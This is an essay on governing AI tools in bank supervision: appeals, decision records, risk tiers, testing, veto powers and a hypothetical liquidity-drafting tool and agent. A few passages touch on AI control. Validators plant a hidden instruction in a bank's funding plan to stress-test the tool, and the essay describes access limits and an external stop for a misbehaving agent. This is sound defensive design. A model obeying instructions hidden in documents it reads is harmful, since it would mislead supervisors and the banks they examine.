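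Any institution that receives a written material supervisory determination from the Federal Reserve can appeal, according to the Boston Fed's *Appeals Process*. The OCC's *Bank Appeals Process* (2026), a notice of the OCC's own proposal, describes the Fed's two levels of appeal panel. The first considers the matter afresh, and the second reviews whether the first panel's decision was reasonable.

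The FDIC's list of appealable matters ends with a broad category that includes any determination affecting the "level of supervisory oversight" of a bank. On its face, this could cover an AI model that puts a bank in a high-risk tier and so brings more examiners. But the deadline for an appeal runs from a written communication, so a bank that is never told its tier has no decision to appeal.

The 1994 statute also requires each agency to have an ombudsman, who acts as a liaison and protects people who complain. The FDIC's ombudsman checks that both sides have received the appeal materials and watches for retaliation by examiners. The OCC's ombudsman can recommend excluding the officials involved in a dispute from the bank's next examination. That could help a bank in conflict with an examiner, but the new examiners would probably use the same AI tool.

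### Auditors who don't need a complaint

An appeal can only correct an error that a bank dislikes. If a model rates a weak bank as sound, the bank has no reason to object, and its depositors and the deposit insurance fund don't know about the rating.

Inspectors general and GAO can look for these errors because they choose their own files and can compare many banks. Federal law also requires an inspector general to review the supervision of a failed bank if the failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million. Such a review might reveal that a model had missed the warning signs, but only after the bank had failed.

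Neither has a fixed duty to test supervisors' AI. One commenter asked the FDIC to arrange for its inspector general to review the new appeals office regularly. The FDIC replied that its board generally doesn't tell the inspector general what to review. This sensibly protects the inspector general's independence, but it also means nobody has to check whether the appeals office can deal with an AI error.

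### Review of the ECB

The ECB's Administrative Board of Review has five members, all from outside the ECB and the national supervisory authorities. It checks whether a decision complies with the SSM Regulation, in both procedure and substance, and gives its opinion within two months. The Supervisory Board must take the opinion into account in a new draft decision, but the new decision can be identical to the old one. A bank can go to court without asking for this review first.

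The EU courts can annul a decision but not a recommendation, so a bank normally can't challenge a non-binding ECB letter in those courts. The courts can order the ECB to produce confidential documents and then decide what the bank may see. They are therefore better placed than an FDIC panel to obtain an AI tool's log, if the ECB kept one.

The European Court of Auditors examines how efficiently the ECB works, including in supervision. In 2016 it complained that the ECB had withheld documents it needed for its first audit of euro area banking supervision, and the two didn't agree on detailed arrangements for access until 2019. The auditors had this trouble with ordinary files, so they may also have trouble getting a supplier's model.

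The European Data Protection Supervisor can order the ECB to stop using personal data unlawfully. That power would help a candidate for a bank's board whom an AI tool had assessed wrongly, but not a bank with a wrong capital requirement, because most of a bank's figures are not personal data. A bank can also complain to the European Ombudsman about maladministration, but the Ombudsman's recommendations don't bind the ECB.

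### Why few informal findings reach a court

Banks rarely use even the internal appeal routes. In 2024, the OCC supervised 1,040 institutions, and its Ombudsman received 11 appeals. The OCC reports that the Ombudsman "upheld" ten, which probably means that the examiners won, and gave a split decision in the other. In its proposal, the OCC says that informal talks may resolve most disputes, but that banks may also doubt the fairness of the process or fear harming their relationship with the agency. These figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

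A bank's fear of retaliation for an appeal is understandable, since the same agency will examine it again. Both the OCC and the FDIC prohibit retaliation, but a bank would find it hard to prove that an examiner had read its files more strictly because of the appeal.

Secrecy also makes a challenge more expensive. To contest a model's output, a bank would probably need a statistician as well as a lawyer, but at the FDIC it must follow a separate process before showing examination material to a consultant. Banks can't compare their cases directly, but the FDIC publishes redacted appeal decisions, which they can cite as precedents.

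A bank that sues over its rating may find that the court won't review it. The main case is *Builders Bank v. FDIC*, which National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Holds Open Narrow Path for Challenging Bank Supervisory Ratings* (2017) called a "rare decision". In 2015, the FDIC gave Builders Bank an overall CAMELS rating of 4. The bank thought it deserved a 3 and sued. The FDIC argued that courts could not review the rating because capital is one of its six parts and the law leaves capital requirements to the agency's discretion.

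Judge Easterbrook's opinion in *Builders Bank v. FDIC* (2017) rejected that argument on narrow grounds. The court held that including capital in the rating doesn't necessarily put the whole rating beyond review, but it didn't decide whether other parts might be unreviewable. It also doubted that a rating is a final decision, which courts normally require before reviewing an agency's action. The FDIC hadn't relied on that point, but it could in another case.

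The court never reviewed the rating itself. Builders Bank merged into a company outside banking, and the case ended as moot in 2019, according to Justia's *Builders Bank, LLC v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corp* (2019). The court also rejected a claim for damages over the higher insurance premiums the bank had paid.

The 2017 opinion gives an example in which the FDIC decides that a bank needs $5 million in capital. The bank has $6 million, but examiners mistakenly record a $1 million asset as a $1 million liability, which reduces the figure to $4 million. Easterbrook wrote that a court could correct this error without questioning the $5 million requirement. A language model that copies a figure into the wrong column makes the same kind of mistake. A bank should therefore have a better chance of getting a court to correct that mistake than to correct an AI-assisted opinion about its managers.

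### What the decision record should contain

A reviewer can't correct a copying error without the original figure and the AI output. Both belong in the decision record, which stores the evidence, reasons, AI outputs and human changes behind a decision.

| What to keep | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Source documents, as they stood when the tool read them | Whether the facts are right and whether the tool missed something |
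| Model, version and settings | Whether a known fault could have affected the decision |
| Instructions, including standing ones that the examiner didn't write | Whether someone steered the tool towards a criticism |
| Complete output | What the tool contributed |
| Human edits and approvals, with times | Whether an official had time to check the draft, and what they changed |
| Rejected alternatives | Whether officials had a different draft or view in front of them |
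| Test results for that version | How often the tool makes mistakes on this kind of task |
| Known faults, including those found later | Whether the agency should have acted differently or should now reopen the decision |

For the earlier example of a finding about a bank's commercial property lending, the record might show that an examiner asked the tool to "list weaknesses in appraisal controls", that the tool cited 20 loan files with out-of-date valuations, and that the examiner approved the draft four minutes later without opening any of the files. An appeal panel could check the 20 files and decide whether the finding was right. An inspector general might be more concerned about how quickly the examiner approved it, especially if other examiners were equally quick.

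Of the evidence a reviewer needs, agencies are most likely to resist providing the rejected alternatives. Examiners don't write down every idea they discard, and they might be less frank if they had to. But a tool can produce five drafts in a minute, and if an official keeps the harshest one, nobody can see that choice in the final text. The agency could save the drafts automatically, without asking examiners to record their thoughts.

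The agency needs to keep the full record when a tool has contributed to a rating, a finding or an order. When a search tool returns original documents, a log of the query and the results is probably enough. The agency also has to protect these records well, because they would contain its doubts about many banks in one place.

Simon writes that the FDIC will develop processes for traceability "wherever possible", which leaves the agency to decide what is possible. Azzutti and Batista go further and want traceability throughout an AI tool's life cycle, with explanations suited to the people who will use them. A bank mainly needs to know which facts counted against it, while an auditor needs data on errors across many banks.

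### Why rerunning the model may not settle a dispute

Even if the agency has kept the documents and the instructions, a reviewer often cannot confirm a language model's answer by running the model again. The answer may differ when nobody has done anything wrong.

The supplier may have withdrawn the version that the agency used. If the tool searches a document store, the store will have changed. Most language models also choose each word partly at random. An agency can often turn off this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, but the answers may still differ between runs.

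Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. A commercial AI service processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and all the text after that word may then differ.

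In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave one model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the software so that the number of requests no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical. An agency that runs its own model could make the same change, but one that buys a commercial service depends on the supplier to make it.

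The stored output is therefore the only reliable evidence of what the examiner saw. Reruns can still show how consistently the tool produces a finding. If a reviewer runs the same version 50 times and it criticises the bank's lending controls in only 30 runs, the criticism's appearance depended largely on chance, and the finding needs good support from the loan files. If the criticism appears in all 50 runs, the tool is consistent but may still be wrong.

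### What the agency may keep secret

US courts recognise a bank examination privilege. In 1992, a federal appeals court in Washington held that it protects examiners' opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material, and that a court can override it for good cause. A list of the loan files a tool retrieved looks factual. A draft that recommends a downgrade looks more like an opinion, although perhaps no official held that opinion when the tool wrote it. A risk score is harder to classify, because it is a calculation that depends on its designers' judgements.

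A bank may need other banks' confidential data to challenge a decision. If a tool flags a bank because its valuations are older than those of 30 similar banks, the bank needs to see the comparison to respond. The agency can often remove the names, but in a small group the bank might still recognise a competitor. The reviewer could check the full data and give the bank a summary.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with suppliers' trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check. She asked the credit agency how it had reached the result, and the agency cited trade secrecy.

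The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand it. The agency might meet this duty by telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If it believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much she could see. National law couldn't settle the question in advance by always putting trade secrets first.

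Like the SCHUFA ruling, this one protects only individuals, but supervisors could adopt its method for banks. An agency could tell the bank in the example whether the tool would still have proposed the finding if the 20 valuations had been up to date, and show the model's details only to the reviewer.

Outside review works only if the agency can get the details of the AI tool. Szczepanik warns that the SEC may not have access to the models and code of its commercial systems, so its reviewers may not either. A court could order the supplier to produce them, but an FDIC appeal gives the bank no right to demand them. The instructions, outputs and edits are easier to obtain, because the agency can save them itself.

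### Errors that appeals don't reveal

Even a complete record of one decision may not show that a tool made the same mistake elsewhere. The best evidence for this comes from two programmes that wrongly accused people of owing money to the state. Both used fairly simple rules, including one that spread a person's income evenly over time, and neither involved banks or modern AI.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 every two weeks for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Their average income over the year is $1,000 every two weeks. A program that uses this average will count $1,000 of income for every two weeks on benefits, when the person earned nothing in that time.

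Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud from October 2013. Claimants had ten days to answer its questions, which often went to online accounts that they no longer checked. Those whom the agency judged dishonest could owe a penalty of four times the disputed benefits. The state later settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to review its fraud decisions up to August 2015, and the results were dreadful:

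| How the agency had decided | Cases reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The two rows total about 44,000 wrong accusations. The cases people handled may have differed from the others, so the gap between the rows doesn't measure how much human involvement helped. But the second row shows that an agency shouldn't leave out decisions just because an official took part.

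Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, averaged people's annual income from tax records and required them to prove they didn't owe money. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging couldn't by itself prove a debt. The government didn't appeal. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so they had little effect on other cases, and the scheme continued for more than two and a half years.

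The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside reviewer, also missed the main problem. Its April 2017 report criticised how the scheme treated people but didn't conclude that averaging was unlawful. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the government reduced it to zero before the court could rule. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

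Banks have more money and better lawyers than most welfare claimants, so they are more likely to notice an error and challenge it. But an agency can end a dispute by changing one bank's rating, and other banks wouldn't hear about it.

Suppose a model misjudges 96 of 400 banks, as in the bad year described earlier, and each misjudged bank has a 1% chance of appealing, which is close to the OCC's rate for 2024. The chance that none of them appeals is 0.99⁹⁶, or 38%. Banks with undeserved bad ratings would presumably appeal more often. At a 10% chance, the agency could expect nine or ten appeals, and someone might well notice the pattern. But if the 96 ratings were too generous, the agency should expect no appeals.

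### Searching for every affected decision

Michigan and Australia both went through years of litigation before they looked for everyone the error had affected. A financial regulator should start that search as soon as it confirms a fault in a model, whether the evidence comes from an appeal, an audit, its own tests or the supplier.

After a search, the agency would reconsider only the decisions that an error in the tool could have changed. Suppose one version of a tool treated valuations in a certain file format as missing. The agency would use its decision records to find every bank whose files included that format while the version was in use. It would then check which results the error could have changed, and have someone decide those cases again without the tool's output. If the agency hadn't recorded the model version, it might have to check all 400 banks.

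The search should also cover decisions that favoured banks, because a tool that couldn't read some valuations may have missed ones that showed losses. Correcting these decisions is less urgent if the bank has since had a full examination, and the agency might reasonably change the rating only for the future. An undeserved bad rating is different because the bank may have paid too much for deposit insurance or lost a merger.

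The strongest objection is that banks and agencies both need to treat old decisions as settled, and courts often do. In *Commission v AssiDomän Kraft Products* (1999), some wood pulp producers had successfully challenged an EU competition decision. Others who hadn't sued asked for their fines back, and the Court of Justice held that the European Commission didn't have to reconsider their cases. An ECB decision with the same model fault could likewise stand against every bank that missed the two-month deadline to challenge it.

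But the pulp producers had received the decision and could have challenged it in time. A bank can't choose to challenge a decision over a model fault it doesn't know about. The ruling also limits only what firms can demand, and doesn't stop an agency from correcting its own mistakes.

Review bodies can't be relied on to start the search. An FDIC panel can combine similar appeals, but the guidelines don't give it the power to reopen the ratings of banks that haven't appealed. A court normally rules only on the decision before it. GAO and the inspectors general can recommend a wider search but can't order one. Unless the agency's own rules require the search, it can correct the rating of the bank that complained and leave the others unchanged.

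## What should an internal policy for AI contain?

The agency's internal policy for AI should include a duty to look for other affected banks. The agency can adopt this policy without waiting for a court or a new law, and much of it can come from controls the agency already has. *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, contains advice from risk managers in seven countries in the Americas. It identifies no entirely new way to manage AI risks and recommends adapting the "three lines of defence" that many central banks use. The unit that uses a tool manages the tool's risks, a second unit challenges that work, and auditors check both.

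An agency still has to decide who can block a tool, how much testing is enough and what to do when an approved tool gets worse. The following example, including its results, is hypothetical. An agency supervises 400 banks, and its liquidity team checks whether each bank could pay its depositors and other creditors if many of them wanted their money at once. For each bank, the team reads cash-flow forecasts, board minutes and a contingency funding plan, which sets out where the bank would borrow in an emergency. The team wants a language model to read these documents and draft a supervisory finding if it detects a weakness.

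### The register entry and the written limit

The team starts by entering the tool in a register. An agency can't monitor a tool it doesn't know about, and a register also saves work. The Reserve Bank of Australia kept a register of approved uses partly to avoid answering the same queries repeatedly, according to GFTN's *GenAI in Action*. The register should list uses rather than products, because an examiner can use the same chatbot to tidy up a memo or to draft a finding.

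| Item | Entry for the liquidity tool |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of the liquidity team, by name |
| Permitted use | Read one bank's liquidity documents and draft a finding for an examiner |
| Forbidden uses | Propose a rating, rank banks, contact a bank, or decide that nobody needs to read a file |
| Model | Supplier, version and date |
| Fallback | Examiners read the files and write the findings themselves |
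| Expiry | One year after approval |

The owner is one person because members of a committee can too easily assume that someone else is watching the tool. If the owner leaves, the approval lapses unless a successor signs the entry.

The written limit matters because a test supports only the use the agency tested. Without a limit, busy examiners might start to treat a blank draft as a reason not to open the file. The drafting tool would then determine which banks get a human review, a use nobody had tested.

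The expiry date stops a temporary approval from becoming permanent by neglect. The FDIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Compliance Plan* similarly requires the chief AI officer to certify or revoke each waiver from M-25-21 every year.

A register is only useful if staff don't bypass it. BIS suggests checking the agency's network traffic for unapproved AI. This would reveal visits to a public chatbot, but not an examiner's use of an approved chatbot for an unapproved purpose. The agency might learn more about such misuse by giving staff a month to register existing uses without penalty.

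### Choosing a risk tier

A risk tier determines how much checking a tool needs. Azzutti and Batista, in their work with Ringe, propose four factors for choosing it:

- **Scope of application:** what the agency uses the tool for, such as sorting documents or recommending a decision.
- **Type of data:** particularly whether the tool processes personal data.
- **Level of autonomy:** how much it does without a person.
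- **Degree of opacity:** how hard it is to understand how the tool reaches its output.

Their lowest tier covers tools for operational work, such as collecting data or making calculations by fixed rules. These tools need only light controls, mainly cybersecurity if they process personal data. A tool moves into the high-risk tier if it is somewhat opaque and autonomous, or if it supports officials' decisions with recommendations that involve personal data. High-risk tools need an impact assessment, transparency about the algorithm and human involvement. Above that tier, tools that users can't meaningfully control or understand are banned.

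The liquidity tool would probably be high-risk because language models are opaque and this one selects what to criticise. The files contain little personal data and an examiner makes the decision, but explaining a finding to the bank would still be a problem.

Other proposals sort tools differently. BIS recommends classifying AI projects by the sensitivity of the information that the model trains on, reads or produces. ACUS's recommendation to US federal agencies, *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), lists matters to consider rather than setting tiers. These include bias, whether officials can explain the output, and whether the tool might reveal a firm's confidential business information. CGAP recommends ethics assessments for "high-risk deployments" but leaves authorities to decide which those are.

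| Proposal | Result for the liquidity tool | What the choice costs |
|---|---|---|
| Azzutti and Batista | Probably high-risk | Staff must judge four factors and may disagree. A strict reading of the ban could exclude most language models. |
| BIS | High, because the files are confidential | A search engine for the same files gets the same classification, though it criticises nobody. |
| ACUS | No tier, only a risk assessment | Every tool needs its own assessment, and two teams may treat similar tools differently. |
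| CGAP | Probably high-risk | A team that wants to avoid the assessment can argue that its tool is not high-risk. |

The BIS method is the easiest to adopt because central banks already classify their information. But it mostly measures the harm from a leak, and a wrong finding can harm a bank even if nothing leaks. The ACUS method adapts best to unusual tools, but an agency could consider everything on the list and still approve a bad tool.

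A simple trigger for further review would prevent some arguments about how to categorize AI tools. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's compliance plan (CFPB, 2025) marks any AI used in "program decisions, public interactions, or oversight activities" for further scrutiny. This probably includes some harmless tools, but reviewing those takes little time.

Another useful idea in the US guidance on banks' models is to assess a model's inherent risk, such as its complexity, together with its materiality, which depends on the model's exposure and purpose (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). For a regulator, exposure could mean the number of banks a tool affects. The other proposals give little weight to this number, although a fault that affects 400 banks is much worse than one that affects four.

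A reasonable compromise is to use these factors for different purposes. Scope, autonomy and the number of banks would set the tier, the sensitivity of the data would set the access limits, and opacity would set the amount of testing. The invented agency has three tiers:

1. Tools that find or organise documents which an examiner then reads.
2. Tools that influence a finding, a rating or the choice of which banks to examine.
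3. Tools that act outside the agency, or take steps that no person approves.

The liquidity tool is in tier 2. A search engine is normally in tier 1, but the agency should move it to tier 2 if it becomes the only way examiners look for documents, because a missed document would then directly affect their findings.

Some things should be off limits in every tier. BIS gives examples of practices to prohibit rather than types of tool:

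- publishing AI-written documents without proper review because they are urgent
- using generative AI in critical processes before it is well calibrated
- training generative AI on sensitive information
- letting a generative AI tool modify its own algorithms.

These bans are easier to apply than a ban on tools that users can't understand, because nobody has to decide how much understanding is enough. The ban on training has the biggest drawback, because a model trained on old examination files might draft better findings. An agency that runs the model on its own secure computers might therefore reasonably allow an exception.

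### Testing the tool on past cases

The liquidity team next compares the tool with human examiners. It takes 300 closed files, removes the original conclusions, and gives the files to a panel of senior examiners who haven't seen those conclusions or the tool's answers. The panel decides whether each bank had a weakness that justified a finding.

The panel must apply the current rules, because a tool that reproduced old findings perfectly could still be wrong under the current ones. The agency also sets the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because a team that wants the tool can usually find a standard the tool meets. Here, the tool must miss no more weaknesses than the original examiners did, and it may wrongly criticise at most 8% of sound banks.

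The panel decides that 60 of the 300 banks had a weakness.

| Type of error | Original examiners | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed weaknesses, out of 60 | 6 (10%) | 3 (5%) |
| Unjustified findings, out of 240 sound banks | 7 (3%) | 12 (5%) |

The tool passes. It seems better at spotting weaknesses but more likely to flag sound banks, though both differences could easily be due to chance. The comparison may also overstate the tool's ability, because a closed file already contains the documents that an examiner thought to request, so the tool didn't have to work out what to request.

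These results are for the tool working alone. The agency must also test examiners using the tool, with drafts that contain planted errors, because examiners will decide which drafts reach a bank.

The panel also looks for invented figures in the tool's 300 outputs and finds none. This doesn't mean the tool never invents figures. If the true rate is *p* and the outputs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* outputs is:

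(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of 300 clean outputs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result would be quite unlikely at rates much above 1%, but the test can't rule out lower rates. The "rule of three" gives the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence as about 3/*n* after *n* outputs with no error. For 300 outputs, that is 1%, or four of the agency's 400 banks each year. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the agency would have to check about 3,000 outputs and find no errors.

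The rule assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they catch only 40%, the limit rises to 1% ÷ 0.4 = 2.5%. The relevant number of cases may also be smaller than the total, because the 240 sound banks provide no evidence about missed weaknesses. Even if the tool had missed none of the 60 weaknesses, it could still be missing up to 3/60, or 5%, of weaknesses in general.

The files must also resemble the cases the tool will be used on. Three hundred files from calm years are weak evidence of how the tool will perform in a banking crisis. The agency should add files from banks that failed or nearly failed, and report those results separately so that they aren't obscured by results from easier cases.

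### Who may veto the tool

People who didn't build or choose the tool, and who don't report to its owner, then validate it. They repeat part of the test on new files and try to make the tool fail, for example by hiding an instruction in a funding plan. In this case, they find that the tool often repeats criticisms from the previous year's examination report, even when they alter the new documents to show that the bank has fixed the problems. The team removes old reports from the tool's input, and the validators test it again.

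The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that people who validate a bank's models need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. This advice also applies to people who validate generative AI. A validator who can only send comments to a more senior manager doesn't have that standing.

The agency's lawyers also have to sign off. They check that an official with legal authority will make each decision and that the draft's format prompts examiners to give the reasons the law requires. The contract must require the supplier to keep the files confidential and notify the agency of updates. The lawyers may notice problems that a technical test would miss. For example, a liquidity tool could easily write that bad publicity might drive depositors away. Under the OCC and FDIC's ban on using reputation risk in supervision, examiners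 would have to tie any such finding clearly and directly to the bank's financial condition, such as its dependence on a few large depositors.

The validators, the lawyers and the head of information security can each veto the tool for reasons within their own field, and the liquidity team can't overrule them. The team saves time if the tool works, but much of the harm from its mistakes would fall on others. The team has also spent months on the tool and would find it hard to abandon. Because the team knows the most about liquidity, it should help choose the test cases, but it shouldn't decide whether the tool passes.

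People with a veto may refuse too often, because they may get the blame for a tool that fails but little credit for one that helps to catch a weak bank. The policy therefore requires them to decide within 30 days and give written reasons. The head of the agency can override a veto, but only in writing and with a copy to the inspector general or another outside auditor. BIS recommends that a separate unit challenge the first line's risk assessments, but a challenge alone doesn't settle who decides when the two disagree.

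### Access limits

The tool gets access only to what its job requires. BIS gives the example of a tool meant only to read documents that is accidentally given permission to delete them. The liquidity tool can read one bank's files at a time, but it can't change them, use the internet or send email. The supplier can't keep the documents or train its models on them.

The agency enforces these limits with technical controls rather than written instructions. An instruction hidden in a bank's document might still lead the tool to write a bad draft, but it couldn't make the tool email the file to someone.

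Access control also makes the veto enforceable. The CFPB requires AI tools to have an "authority to operate" before deployment. If the agency's systems block any tool without one, a team can't start using a tool before it's approved.

### An update, a suspension and an appeal

The agency approves the tool, and for eight months it works about as well as it did in the test. It proposes a finding for roughly 23% of banks, and examiners reject some of the drafts. Then the supplier withdraws the model and offers a new version.

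The policy requires a retest before any new version goes into use. US banking agencies left generative AI out of their model guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Rapid change is a reason to retest often, even if it may also be a good reason not to write detailed rules.

The team runs the new version on 60 of the original 300 files. The results are almost the same as before, and the validators approve the update. But most of those 60 files are short. In long files, the new version often skips the appendices, where many banks report their tests of emergency borrowing and list the assets they have already pledged to lenders. The tool now wrongly reports that some banks did not run these tests. It also fails to flag some banks that have already pledged much of the collateral they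 would need in an emergency.

Monitoring detects the change. Over the next five weeks, the tool reads 40 banks' files and proposes 18 findings, up from the usual nine or so. The policy requires an alert at 15 or more. An unchanged tool would reach 15 in about one in 36 five-week periods, so the agency can expect a false alarm every three or four years. An unchanged tool would propose 18 or more findings in less than one in 500 such periods.

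The validators can suspend the tool immediately, without the liquidity team's agreement. They start by cutting off access, as in the Treasury plan described earlier. Examiners then go back to reading the files themselves, which is slower but still possible because the agency has kept them in practice. One person can decide to suspend the tool, but restarting it requires all the original approvals, because a few days without the tool usually do less harm than a few more wrong findings.

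The owner writes an incident report explaining what happened, which banks it affected and why the retest missed the fault. BIS recommends sending such reports to the committee that oversees AI and looking for the root cause. Here the choice of test files is as much a root cause as the model, so the team adds long files to every future retest.

The report also leads the agency to check its other tools. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, banks should consider the combined risk from models that depend on the same data, assumptions or methods. The register shows that a tool for reading capital plans uses the same model, so the validators test that tool too.

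By then, examiners have rejected seven of the 18 draft findings and sent the other 11 to banks. One bank appeals. According to the finding, it has never tested its emergency borrowing, but the test results are in Appendix F of its funding plan. The letter disclosed that an AI tool had drafted the finding, as ACUS recommends when a tool gave "a meaningful basis" for an action. The bank asks for the decision record, which shows that the tool never cited Appendix F and that the examiner didn't open it. The agency withdraws the finding.

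The agency then rechecks all 40 files and finds that five of the 11 findings were wrong, although only one of those banks had appealed. It also finds two weak banks that the tool had passed as sound and that had no reason to complain.

The last part of the policy covers notice to external reviewers. The agency sends the appeal body and the inspector general the register, the validation reports and any overrides of a veto. It also tells them about each suspension within ten days, including the model version and the dates of use. An appeal panel would then know about a fault in the tool even if the examiners' submission didn't mention it, and the inspector general could review the tool without waiting for a bank to fail. In the euro area, the ECB could give the same notice to its Administrative Board of Review and to the European Court of Auditors.

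### When the tool becomes an agent

Suppose the team now wants the tool to look for missing documents and ask banks for them. The drafting tool can only report that a test result seems to be missing, while an agent could ask the bank for it before anyone drafts a finding. But an agent with the fault described above would have asked banks for documents they had already sent.

The agent needs a new register entry and moves to tier 3. The old approval doesn't carry over, because a tool that drafts well may still act badly. Kurshan and colleagues suggest matching an AI system's autonomy to the risk of its task, with human approval or other tight limits in high-risk, adversarial or client-facing settings and more freedom in controlled internal work. Their proposal mainly concerns financial firms, but a regulator's contact with a bank is high-risk and sometimes adversarial.

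| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search files the agency already holds on the bank | The agent may act alone | It has read-only access to one bank's files |
| Request a document on a standard list | An examiner approves each request | The bank may have to comply, and the request may reveal a concern |
| Ask the bank a question in the agent's own words | An examiner edits the question and sends it | The bank may treat a careless question as an instruction |
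| Send a finding, change a rating or contact anyone else | Forbidden | Only officials have the authority, and the agency may be unable to undo the harm |

Liquidity is a particularly sensitive subject. A request on a Friday evening for a bank to confirm that it can meet Monday's withdrawals might be a routine check, but if it leaked, it could start the run that the regulator is trying to prevent.

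The agency also has the agent stop after five requests to one bank and wait for an examiner to look at the whole case, because an examiner who has to approve 50 requests a day will soon approve them out of habit. The agent has its own user account, so its actions are recorded separately from the examiner's, and it can't change its own instructions or permissions.

Testing an agent is harder because small errors add up. If it takes 20 steps in a case and each has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. So 300 steps without an error would be weak evidence that the agent is reliable. The agency needs to test complete cases, and 300 of those without a serious error would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 1% per case. It can run these tests against a simulated bank so that no real bank receives a stray request. The tests should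 include failures as well as normal cases. CGAP suggests modelling miscommunication between agents, for example.

Monitoring also has to be faster. Kurshan and colleagues argue that AI agents need real-time oversight, not just periodic reviews. The five-week count that revealed the drafting fault would be too slow for an agent that can send dozens of messages in an hour. The agency needs an automatic stop for events that should never happen, such as an attempt to open another bank's file. A separate program should control that stop, because an agent that has gone wrong may not stop itself.

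### The cost for small authorities

Many authorities don't have the money or staff to do all of this. If two panel members each spent three hours on every file, the 300-file test would take 1,800 hours, roughly one examiner's working year. CGAP reports that 60% of authorities in emerging economies worry that their suptech budgets are inadequate, compared with 36% in advanced economies. About 40% of those in emerging economies also cite limited technical or data skills as a barrier.

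An authority may have too few files to test a tool well, whatever its budget. One that supervises 30 banks may have only 30 recent liquidity files. Even if the tool made no errors on any of them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. More effort won't produce more files, so the authority should use tools in ways that make errors less harmful. A search tool that fails on one query in ten can still be useful if examiners also know where to look for the documents, but a tool that wrongly criticises one bank in ten is much harder to justify.

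Small authorities can also share the work. CGAP describes the Banking Supervision Application, a system shared by 21 central banks in Africa and Asia, which will gain AI features. The central banks could jointly pay for one thorough validation, and an examiner from one country could act as the independent validator for another. But one fault could then affect all 21 countries. Each central bank would still need a short local test, especially if its banks write in a language other than English, because most leading models are trained mainly on English text.

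The policy's register, written limit, named owner and power to suspend require little more than staff time and management attention, so even a very small authority should have them. An authority without the resources to test a tool that drafts findings should probably not use one yet.

### Whether the checks take too long

Excessive caution also carries risks. *Regulating with AI* (2026), from the South African think tank Cenfri, argues that it may be more dangerous than speed, and cites Michael Hsu, a former head of the OCC, who saw equal risks in moving too slowly and too fast. According to S&P Global's *Closing the gap*, 30% of financial institutions report broad deployment of generative AI, while 2% of supervisory authorities use it widely.

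Those figures don't show that authorities should reach 30%. Some of the firms' use is in marketing or customer service, and a regulator can learn to examine banks' AI without using the same tools to write findings. Still, if a tool would help catch weak banks, the agency misses some of them every month it spends testing.

The liquidity test gives a rough idea of the harm a three-month delay would do. If 80 of the agency's 400 banks have a weakness each year, examiners who miss 10% will miss eight, while a tool that misses 5% will miss four. The delay would therefore mean missing about one more weak bank, assuming the difference in the test wasn't due to chance. It would also avoid one or two unjustified draft findings. Missing a weak bank matters, but the agency can reasonably accept that risk to find out whether the tool works.

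The policy can also reduce delay by matching the checks to each tool's tier. BIS's *Starting with the basics* (2025), a survey of generative AI in supervision, found that most tools already in use did basic document processing. An agency could approve many of these in a week or two. Cenfri recommends that many regulators begin with small, low-risk projects and build legal, technical and appeal arrangements before they try riskier ones.

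The agency can test tier 2 tools on live work while it waits. The tool drafts findings for current examinations, but the examination team doesn't see them until the examiners have finished. This takes computing time and some of the validators' time, but it can't affect a bank, and it provides more recent evidence than closed files.

Emergencies are the hardest case. During a bank run, an examiner might have hours rather than weeks to read a large file. The head of the agency could approve an untested tool for 30 days, but only to find and summarise documents for people who will check the originals. The access limits and logs should stay in place, because in a crisis leaked information would do the most harm and examiners will have the least time to notice the tool's mistakes.

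### Whether disclosure helps banks game the tool

ACUS recommends that agencies disclose on their websites which algorithmic tools they meaningfully use to investigate or inspect firms, and describe the sources and nature of the data. A bank could use some of this information to its advantage. If it knows that a tool reads its contingency funding plan, it may hire a consultant to write a plan that sounds reassuring.

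Some of that response would be welcome, because a bank that adds a missing borrowing test to its plan reduces its risk if it runs the test. The danger is that a bank improves only the plan's wording. An agency can limit this by being careful about what information it shares and with whom.

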